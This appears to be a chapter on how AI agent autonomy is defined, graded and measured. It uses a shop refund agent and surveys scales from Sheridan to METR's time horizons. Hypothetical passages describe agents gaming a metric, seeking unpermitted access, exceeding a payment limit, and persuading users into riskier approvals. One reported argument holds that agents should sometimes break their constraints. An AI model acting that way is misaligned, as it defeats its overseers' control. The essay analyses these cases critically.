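| Who supplies missing knowledge? | Nobody; without a scan it doesn't pay | Staff, after it has attached a label | Staff, by pasting it in | The agent, if its tools can find it; otherwise staff |
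| Who grants access? | The shop, to order records and payments under £50 | The shop, to incoming mail | Staff, to whatever they paste in | The shop, to mail, order records and payments |
| Who corrects errors? | The programmer, by rewriting a condition | Staff, message by message | Staff, before they send the draft | The agent, if a tool result reveals the error; otherwise staff, perhaps after it has paid |
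| Who judges that the work is done? | The programmer, in advance | Staff | Staff | The agent decides when to stop; the manager has to judge the result |

The chatbot's column fits the description of a semi-autonomous agent in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook. A person may supply such an agent's perception and carry out the task.

The fixed rule pays refunds without staff, but it depends on its programmer for everything it does. The programmer decided what counts as a valid claim, which records matter and what to do when a record is missing. This dependence is easy to overlook because the programmer did the work long ago. It becomes obvious when the shop starts selling furniture, which customers return by van without a parcel label. The rule then rejects every furniture claim until someone rewrites it.

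The agent needs much less instruction than the rule or the chatbot. A programmer had to spell out every condition for the rule, and staff have to prompt the chatbot for every message. But the shop has to give the agent more access. The rule can pay only when certain fields in a record have certain values, while the agent can use its tools in circumstances that nobody listed beforehand.

The agent also leaves people with more to judge. Anyone who has read the rule's conditions can work out from an order record what the rule will do, so a thorough check of the conditions covers thousands of refunds. The manager can learn very little about what the agent did with the boots by checking its instruction. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) observes that automation gives its operators additional work, including monitoring.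 If the manager reads ten of the 41 cases at random and the agent has made mistakes in two, the chance of missing both is 31/41 × 30/40, or about 57%. The manager gives one instruction instead of requesting 41 drafts, but may still need to read most of the 41 results.

### Three other definitions

Many writers use "autonomy" to mean something other than Castelfranchi's relation. For Russell and Norvig, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. They imagine a clock whose owner will travel from California to Australia. If the manufacturer knew the date of the trip and added a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment, the clock would adjust correctly, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer.

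Russell and Norvig consider this kind of autonomy good engineering, because built-in assumptions eventually fail. A dung beetle that loses the ball of dung it was going to plug its nest with goes through the motions of plugging the nest anyway. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and checks the burrow before pulling the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, and it will do this dozens of times without changing its plan. The fixed rule that turns down every furniture claim would similarly keep doing so after its assumptions had failed.

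*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) finds two ideas in the everyday use of the word "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an "autonomous region". A machine can have one without the other. Because failure would have been so expensive, NASA had a sizeable team of engineers closely direct the early Mars rovers instead of fully using their ability to act by themselves. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite mistake is over-trust, where people leave a machine free to act in a situation it can't handle. The paper also stresses that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation, so a thermostat that is highly self-sufficient in a living room might not be self-sufficient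 at all in Antarctica.

Of the six questions, self-sufficiency mostly covers those about knowledge and correcting errors, and self-directedness mostly covers those about starting, access and, to some extent, goals. Sources don't use these terms entirely consistently, though. *Test Agents* describes self-directedness as the ability to choose one's own goals, which is closer to Castelfranchi's motivational autonomy than to what the rovers lacked.

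The philosophical sense of autonomy is older. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Omicini quotes a definition of moral autonomy as the capacity to deliberate and give oneself the moral law instead of following other people's commands. Gomila and Amengual (2012), in *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, apply this to robots. They distinguish between guaranteeing that a robot behaves permissibly and giving it the abilities it would need to take part in moral life, and they argue that only the second would be full autonomy. A £50 limit on refunds is an example of the first, since it restricts the shop's software whether or not the software has any principles.

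To see how far these definitions differ, suppose the refund agent keeps notes between runs. After several disputes, it has noted that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, so it now waits a day before refunding that courier's parcels. The manager still has to approve every payment.

By Russell and Norvig's definition, this agent has gained autonomy because its own experience now determines part of its behaviour, regardless of the approvals. By Bradshaw and colleagues' account, where the approvals matter a great deal, the agent is fairly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness. If its judgement is as good as it looks, the manager is relying on it too little. Under the philosophical definition, the learning and the approvals are both secondary. To be autonomous, the agent would have to wait because of a principle it has adopted as its own, perhaps that a shop shouldn't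 pay for goods it hasn't received, and a note about a courier isn't such a principle.

The fixed rule has learned nothing, so it has no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, but it is as self-directed as any system in the shop and self-sufficient within its narrow task. Russell and Norvig acknowledge in a footnote that people also use the word for machines that no human is directly controlling, and they describe their own sense as stronger. "Different" would be more accurate, because the agent that needs approval for every payment meets their definition while under immediate human control, and the fixed rule runs without that control but doesn't meet their definition.

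Russell and Norvig's definition is also hard to apply to language models. A model acquires almost all its knowledge in training, and its developers never specified most of it. If training counts as the model's own experience, the draft-writing chatbot is highly autonomous, even though staff have to send every email it drafts. If training counts as built-in knowledge, only what the agent learns while working, such as its note about the courier, makes it autonomous. The second reading seems more useful to the shop, because it concerns whether the agent can cope when something changes. But Russell and Norvig wrote about designers who knew what they were building in, and the people who train language models only partly know this.

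### Whether goals from people rule out autonomy

A common objection to calling any AI system autonomous is that people gave it its goals. This objection depends on two assumptions, that a system is autonomous only if its goals are its own and that a goal supplied by someone else can't be its own.

Accepting the first assumption is largely a choice of definition. *Emergence of Autonomy in Contemporary Artificial Agents* makes this criticism of an article by Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas, which denies that artificial systems can be genuinely autonomous. The commentary accepts that their conclusion is sound but says that it seems to follow simply from their definitions. Someone who uses "autonomy" to mean motivational autonomy is entitled to say that the refund agent has none, even though it works without staff for hours at a time.

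The second assumption, that a goal from outside can never become one's own, has a bigger problem, because it would mean that hardly anyone has goals of their own. Castelfranchi lists several origins for goals. Evolution or a designer may supply them, or the agent may learn them, adopt them from others as orders and norms, or discover them by reasoning about how to achieve something else. People have goals of all these kinds.

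*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) avoids the problem by defining autonomy by who has authority over a system now, rather than by where its goals came from. It counts an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over its behaviour, even if someone else wrote all its goals. By this standard, a self-driving car is "delegated", because its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip. The refund agent is also delegated, because the manager can still change or withdraw the instruction. If the shop closed and everyone with that authority gave it up while the agent kept running on a forgotten server, the agent would become autonomous without any change to its software. The objection misses that this forgotten agent would be much more worrying than the supervised one, even though its goal came from the same person.

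The objection is still right that the refund agent is carrying out somebody else's wishes as long as the manager can rewrite its goal. But such a system can also do things nobody told it to do, because a stated goal rarely specifies the steps towards it. A system with executive autonomy has to form subgoals, and the person who stated the goal may never have thought of them.

Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner measures its performance by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. Suppose the floor holds 100 grams of dirt and takes an hour to clean. A robot that cleans the floor once and stops scores 100, while one that tips the dirt out and cleans it up again every hour scores about 800. A system that chooses its actions by predicting the score will therefore dirty the floor if it can, although its owner wants the floor clean. The later edition of *Intelligent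 Agents* recommends measuring what one wants, for example by awarding a point for each clean square at each moment. Tipping out the dirt would then lower the score.

A better measure solves the vacuum cleaner's problem, but even a well-stated goal can lead to unwelcome subgoals. Suppose the manager tells the refund agent to pay every customer who is owed money and nobody else, which is exactly what the manager wants. To find out who is owed money, the agent may need warehouse records that it has no permission to open. Looking for a way into them then becomes a useful step, even though the manager would have refused it if asked.

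A defender of the objection could reply that an agent that invents subgoals is still following orders, because subgoals are only means. This is correct in Castelfranchi's terms, where choosing the means is executive autonomy, however inventive the choice. But it gives the manager little reassurance, since opening the warehouse records has the same consequences whether it was the agent's ultimate goal or a step towards someone else's. The line between means and ends also may not be fixed. Castelfranchi says that an agent can acquire new ultimate goals when a means becomes an end. The language model that sometimes went to fetch a key after researchers had removed the door may look like a small case of this, though it may only have learned that keys are usually worth picking up.

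## Levels of autonomy, and how they differ from capability and permission

Each of the six questions about the refund agent has its own answer, and some of those answers change when a courier's website goes down. Engineers, managers and regulators usually want something shorter, so they grade autonomy in levels. A level is informative only if you know what it measures. Some scales measure what a system can do, some measure what people let it do without asking, and several mix the two.

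### From undersea robots to driverless cars

The best-known scale comes from work on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of such a vehicle's arms and sensors. Nobody could yet build a robot that did this work by itself, so the practical question was which parts to hand over to the computer.

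Their scale has ten levels. In the short version that most people quote, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

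The lower levels of this scale describe who chooses and triggers an action, but levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human finds out afterwards. A refund agent that emails the manager a summary of its payments is at level 7, and one that only keeps a log for the manager to open is at level 8. Both may pay the same customers, but the difference matters because the manager can only correct payments he or she knows about.

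The scale also treats a job as a single decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different level. For example, if the shop's manager has to approve every payment, the refund agent still gathers the order record and the courier's page, works out that the boots have arrived and decides on a refund without help, and it needs a person only for the last function, making the payment.

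SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the best-known levels of autonomy, which apply to cars. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. At level 4 no one ever needs to take over as long as the car stays within a stated domain, such as certain streets in good weather. At level 5 the car drives itself without any such limit.

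These levels describe how the driver and the car divide the driving, not the car's skill. A level 4 shuttle that can only circle a car park may drive much worse than a level 2 car that can handle motorways. SAE bases the level on what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, not on how well the feature does it.

Robots other than cars vary more in their work and surroundings. In the 2000s, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. It has three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and independence from humans. The refund agent would score high on independence and fairly low on the other two, while a Mars rover under close direction from Earth would score roughly the reverse. Averaging each system's scores might give both the same grade.

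### Scales for AI agents

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out two scales, one for performance and one for autonomy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) The performance scale compares a system with skilled adults. The autonomy scale runs from no AI to AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. Morris and colleagues write that better performance "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but that people may prefer a lower level for some tasks, for safety or other reasons, even when a system could manage a higher one.

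Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the driving levels to artificial agents in general, grading how far an agent makes decisions independently of its human teammate:

- Level 0, no autonomy: a factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence of movements, even if the part it should pick up is missing.
- Level 1, support: a grammar checker whose suggestions the user accepts or rejects.
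- Level 2, occasional autonomy: a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room by itself but needs help with new obstacles.
- Level 3, limited autonomy: a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
- Level 4, full autonomy under constraints: a warehouse robot that runs the inventory inside a fence, where supervisors can override it.
- Level 5, full autonomy: a digital agronomist that plans planting, irrigation and harvests, and revises its long-term strategy, without human oversight.

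Mirsky's scale measures how much a system decides for itself rather than how long it can run without people. The factory arm has no autonomy on this scale, even though it may run all day without anyone's help, as the shop's fixed rule may.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale on which the user supplies less input and the developer writes less of the code at each higher level. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then calls tools, then decides whether to go on to another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. But a system that needs less user input doesn't always have less developer-written code. The fixed rule needs no input from staff, which suggests a high level, but a developer wrote all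 of its code, which puts it at the lowest.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington, grades autonomy by what is left for the user to do. To show that the levels don't depend on the technology, the paper illustrates each one with the same model, tools, computer and request. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents.

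| Level and user's role | How the research request goes | Control the developer must provide | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | The user invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent share a plan; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Either can hand work to the other, and both see the progress | OpenAI's Operator |
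| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore further | Ways for the user to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4. Approver | The agent decides nearly everything; the user supplies passwords and confirms the report's format | Requests for approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its activity log | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

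A collaborator can take over the agent's work directly, for instance by editing its draft, while a consultant may only be able to ask for changes. A consultant says what the report should look like, whereas an approver accepts or rejects a format the agent proposes. An observer can only switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They see a better case for it inside a simulation that can't affect the outside world, or where the material is so complicated that users would only introduce mistakes.

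Morris and colleagues also use the words "consultant" and "collaborator", but to describe the AI, so their consultant is a system that gives advice only when asked. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. A medical agent that acts only when a chatbot agent calls it has level 1 autonomy, but it may work all day without involving a human. The level describes how much the agent depends on its user, which is the same as human dependency only if the user is a person.

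### Grading the refund agent

The shop's refund agent could have two versions. The unattended version pays customers by itself, consults the manager only when it is stuck, and emails a summary at the end. The supervised version is identical except that the manager approves every payment.

| Scale | What it measures | Unattended version | Supervised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | Who decides on an action, and what the human finds out | 7 | 5 |
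| Mirsky, 0 to 5 | How far the agent decides without its human teammate | 3 | 2 |
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | The user's role | 4 | 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues, five steps | How little the user and the developer's code determine | Fourth step | Fourth step |

The ten-level scale separates the two versions most clearly because it applies to one decision at a time, and the decision here is whether to pay. If the decision were which web page to open, both versions would score 7 or more.

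On Mirsky's scale, the unattended agent resembles the surgical robot, since it chooses when to hand a case to a person. The supervised agent seems closest to the vacuum cleaner, since it does well-defined parts of the job alone but can't finish a refund without a person.

Feng and colleagues' scale puts both versions at level 4, although one requests the manager's approval for every payment and the other may not request it for any. At this level the user is an approver, who resolves problems the agent can't solve and signs off consequential actions under conditions the user has set. The number of requests doesn't affect the level. But if the manager had to use the same approval button for every tool call, including opening each email, the manager would be an operator and the agent would drop to level 1.

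Mitchell and colleagues' scale also doesn't distinguish between the two versions, but for a different reason. Both run the same loop, in which the model chooses each step and when to stop. Approval affects whether a payment goes through, but it barely changes the developer's code or the model's role in choosing steps.

A shop that reads "level 4" in a product description should check which scale it refers to. On SAE's scale, a level 4 car never needs a driver to take over, while a level 4 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale stops and waits whenever it needs a password.

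### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, which is what the agent can do if people allow it to. Their example supports this, since the same agent appears at all five levels of autonomy. They contrast this with earlier scales, including that of Morris and colleagues, which they read as suggesting that powerful capabilities are useful mainly at the higher levels. This reading is slightly unfair to Morris and colleagues, who explicitly leave room for capable systems at low levels.

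*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. It compares an AI agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a signature first. Each system receives one grade for capability, from C1 to C5, and another for the autonomy the company allows, from A1 to A5. A C1 system recognises patterns, a C3 system plans and uses tools on a task that people have defined, and a C5 system could run an entire operation. At A1 people call the system for each task, at A2 it only gives advice, at A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

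Reviewers grade the capability first, and this sets the highest permission they may consider. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they move down a level and ask again. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

If autonomy simply followed from capability, every capable system would be free and every weak one restricted. There are systems of all four kinds.

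ExxonMobil allows two of its AI systems less autonomy than they are capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps", has one specialised agent locate them and another diagnose the cause, and then starts a repair job. Zheng and colleagues grade its capability as C4, but the company runs it at A3 because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The second answers engineers' questions about roughly 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but the company lets it only advise (A2) because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

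The unattended refund agent is both **capable and free**. ExxonMobil's data system would be too if the company let it decide on its own repairs, and its model wouldn't need to change.

**Weak and restricted.** The shop's classifier attaches a label and staff do the rest. A grammar checker that only makes suggestions is similar.

A system can have little capability and still act without supervision. Feng and colleagues' agent that only does calculations is one example, and the shop's fixed rule, which is even less capable, is another.

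Weak systems that act freely are hard to fit under Zheng and colleagues' ceiling. Their table allows a C1 system at most A1, the level at which people call it for each task. The fixed rule is C1 at best, but it works within a policy that people set in advance and nobody supervises its steps, which is close to their description of A5. Elsewhere they say, sensibly, that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. The rule is safe to leave alone mainly because a programmer limited it to one kind of decision and £50, rather than because of its capability.

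Capability does limit the choice of level in another way, because an agent at level 3 or 4 has to know when to consult the user or ask for approval. Feng and colleagues list both among their open questions. Shapira and colleagues' agents could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners, so they would have made poor level 4 agents however their developers described them. The lowest and highest levels are easier to build, because the user decides everything as an operator and nothing as an observer. A developer can also avoid relying on the agent's judgement by using a checkpoint, which always stops the agent at a predetermined step. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes this from an escalation, in which the agent decides that it should stop. The manager's approval of every payment is a checkpoint, and even a fairly incapable agent can stop at one.

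The separation is also harder to maintain when measuring autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a standby user answers its requests for approval, then also gives feedback, and so on, until the agent reaches the target. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to get there.

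This works for the supervised refund agent if the approval step stays in place during the test. The agent can't pay anyone until the standby user starts approving payments, so it is rated level 4. But suppose the shop gives an incompetent agent free access to its payment system. In the test, it fails both alone and with approvals, and succeeds only when a user does half the work, so it is rated level 2. In the shop, it would keep paying the wrong customers with nobody involved. For an agent like this, the test measures how much help it should have, which is a fact about its capability.

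### Reach and reversibility

Safin and Balta add a second scale, for agency, which Feng and colleagues keep separate from autonomy. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. At the first level, a model can only reason about the text people give it. At the second, it has safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields, and at the third it can read outside sources but change nothing. At the fourth, it can write things that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments.

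A tool increases an agent's agency only if it adds something useful for the current task. A second courier-tracking website gives the refund agent no more agency if it shows the same parcels as the first. Access to information matters as well as access to actions, because an agent that can't see the order records can't do much with a payment system.

Safin and Balta plot systems on two axes, autonomy and agency. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard has a lot of autonomy and little agency. An agent that updates an official database, but only when an operator triggers each step, has little autonomy and a lot of agency. They consider both kinds practical even under strict rules. An agent with a lot of both is the most valuable in theory and the hardest to deploy. It might carry out an entire procurement process while a person only monitors it.

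Safin and Balta describe autonomy and agency as "coupled" and criticise Feng and colleagues for treating them as independent. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Feng and colleagues mean that a developer can build any combination, while Safin and Balta mean that some combinations are unwise. They argue that an agent that works alone gives people fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so it should have less power to make serious ones. They sketch curves of equally workable combinations but don't assume a formula for them.

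The two top levels of agency differ in whether people can undo what the agent does. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on how the tool works and how much money or effort it takes in practice to reverse the result, regardless of who approved it. If the agent sends £38 to the wrong customer's bank account, the shop has the same trouble getting it back whether or not the manager clicked "approve" first.

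Approval reduces how many mistakes get through, while reversibility reduces the loss from each one. Suppose the agent gets 5% of its refunds wrong and each wrong refund costs £38. The expected loss is 0.05 × £38, or £1.90 per refund. A manager who catches half of the mistakes beforehand brings this down to 95p, but each mistake that gets through still costs £38. If the shop instead pays in store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, a mistake may cost almost nothing, even without approval or any change to the agent's autonomy.

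Zheng and colleagues write that reversibility decreases as autonomy increases, which is true of the permissions they would grant but not of the actions themselves. At A3, their agents may act without approval if the action is reversible or if some other safeguard limits the damage. This is a reasonable rule for deciding which actions need approval, but it only works if reviewers judge each action separately. In their own example, a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled program are reversible, while commands to an industrial chemical process aren't.

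An action that is reversible in principle may not be reversible in practice if nobody notices the mistake in time. Zheng and colleagues describe their data system's repairs as reversible, but warn that an unsupervised repair could silently reduce the quality of the data. Other systems might then use the bad data for weeks before anybody noticed. Similarly, the shop can cancel store credit only until the customer spends it.

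### Agents that exceed their authority

A capable agent might exceed the autonomy that people grant it. Suppose the manager instructs the refund agent to ask before paying more than £100, but it pays £130 without asking because the customer has threatened to leave a bad review. The manager is still officially an approver, but did not approve this payment. The agent acted with more autonomy than its authority allowed, where authority means what the responsible people permit it to do.

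Feng and colleagues define autonomy only by how an agent is *designed* to operate, so by their definition the agent is still at level 4 and has malfunctioned. This protects the claim that autonomy is a design decision, but only by making it partly true by definition. The manager cares about what the agent will actually do, and choosing a level isn't enough to determine that.

How much the objection matters depends on how the shop enforces the limit. If the payment software rejects any amount over £100 without a code from the manager, the agent would have to get the code or find another way to pay. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, it holds only as long as the model follows it. Zheng and colleagues rely on software for much of this enforcement. Their data system passes the user's identity to every tool, caps how many times an agent can repeat its loop, and keeps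 records that nobody can alter.

An agent can also gain autonomy without breaking a rule. Feng and colleagues point out that a user who loses interest may start approving everything, and that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions. The agent would still be classed as level 4, but in practice the user would be an observer.

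Mirsky thinks agents should sometimes go beyond their constraints. The warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and a self-driving car might break the speed limit for a passenger who needs a doctor. Mirsky's model is the guide dog, which is trained to refuse a command to step in front of a car. At level 5, where no constraints are left, disobedience would mean rejecting the whole mission.

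The guide dog example is persuasive because refusing to move is nearly always safe and trainers teach the dog when to refuse, but breaking a fence is different. If the warehouse's owners want the robot to do this in an emergency, they have authorised it to judge what counts as an emergency, so the fence is no longer a firm limit and the robot has more autonomy than "level 4" suggests. If they don't want it to, the robot is doing what the refund agent did with the £130, though perhaps for a better reason. An outside observer might find it hard to tell these cases apart, since in both the robot breaks the fence because it judges that it should.

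Feng and colleagues' proposal for "autonomy certificates" must address the same problem. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. An independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would be part of the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. A new tool or environment would require a renewal.

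Certificates could help people who combine agents from different developers. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for someone to give them work, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or check it. Certificates could also help testers decide what to examine, such as long-term planning in a level 5 agent or how a level 3 agent decides when to consult its user.

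However, a certificate that an agent goes "no higher" than level 4 is a claim about every situation the agent will meet, and tests cover only some of them. Suppose an agent that needs approval for every payment asks for it in all of 300 independent test cases. The testers can be 95% confident only that the agent's rate of failing to ask is below about 1%. In a shop with 41 requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean an unapproved payment every two or three days. This estimate also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones, and a customer trying to manipulate the agent will look for cases unlike those tested. A payment system that can't pay without the manager's code would be better evidence than any number of passed tests.

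The certified level wouldn't measure danger either, as Feng and colleagues explain. Some companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. A level 5 agent might do this while a level 4 agent fails because it needs one approval. If a user can give that approval with a click, the two agents are about equally risky.

### One number or several

In its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The Board argued that a system can be at several levels at once, because it may carry out some functions alone and need a person for others. It also objected that levels direct attention to the computer, when the results depend on the computer and its operator together. The supervised version of the refund agent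 illustrates the first objection, since it is at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale when it opens a web page and at level 5 when it pays.

Later writers have responded by describing systems by several properties instead of a single grade. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) lists four properties that make a system more agentic: underspecification, or how far it can achieve a goal without being told how; directness of impact, or how far it affects the world without a human in between; goal-directedness, or how far its designers built or trained it to achieve a particular objective; and long-term planning.

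This explains why the fixed rule has been hard to grade. It scores high on directness, because no one reviews its decisions before they affect the customer's money, and low on the other three. The unattended agent also scores high on directness, but it scores high on underspecification too, since "clear the refund queue" leaves it to work out the steps. If the manager starts approving payments, the agent's directness falls and its other scores stay the same. A single grade would either leave out the approvals or make the agent look more like the rule than it is.

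Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can perceive and change its environment), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of the tasks it can do. They rate autonomy separately from the other properties, which other scales tend to mix into it. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars both choose their own moves, but only the cars can physically injure people.

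Profiles address only part of the Defense Science Board's criticism, because they separate properties of the whole system, while the board was also concerned with differences between one system's functions. The supervised refund agent affects the world directly when it emails a customer but only indirectly when it issues a refund, so a single directness score still averages the two. Avoiding this would require a profile for each tool, which would be more accurate, but far fewer people would read it.

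The other difficulty is that deciding whether to deploy a system tends to turn its profile back into one number. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including separate ones for autonomy, authority to act, reach into other systems and reversibility, and then sorts them into three risk tiers. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or has level 5 autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, so low scores elsewhere can't hide a serious danger.

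Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, meant to help separate medium from low risk, but under their stated rules it never affects the result. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, which makes the average 1 too, and any score of 2 makes it at least medium-risk. The tier is therefore the highest of the twelve scores. The refund agent scores 3 for reach because it uses other companies' systems, including the courier's website, so it is high-risk whether or not the manager approves its payments. The shop could see the effect of the approvals only in the twelve separate scores.

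## Measuring what an agent can do without help

A shop that knows its refund agent's autonomy level still doesn't know how much work the agent can finish correctly by itself. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

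### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four files, takes a person about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

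To find these lengths, the team timed professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The team estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

They then ran each model about eight times on each task, with tools and without human help, and scored every run as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

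P = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

P is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so going from one minute to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight. When t equals h, the exponent is 0 and P is one half. The fitting procedure chooses the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

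METR's December 2025 result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on the original suite, is a good example. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These two numbers determine b. Setting P to 0.8 and rearranging the formula gives

b(log2 289 − log2 27) = ln(0.8/0.2)

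The difference between the logarithms is 3.42 and the right-hand side is 1.39, so b is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.41), which is about two thirds.

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

This slow decline means that the model still has a fair chance at eight-hour tasks, but also that giving it shorter tasks doesn't make it much safer to leave alone. To reduce failures from one in two to one in five, its user has to make the tasks less than a tenth as long. Even then, if the agent does ten unrelated 27-minute tasks, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or 11%. Somebody has to find the mistakes, and the time horizon can't be used to predict which tasks contain them.

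In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The curve would put Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that number is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no scoring errors. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

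### Do agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes are those a person would need. Success then declines like radioactive decay:

P = 0.5^(t/h)

If a long task were a chain of subtasks, each with its own chance of going wrong, and the agent couldn't recover from any failure, then an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work and a 12.5% chance of finishing three.

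Under this model, the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, came fairly close, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27.

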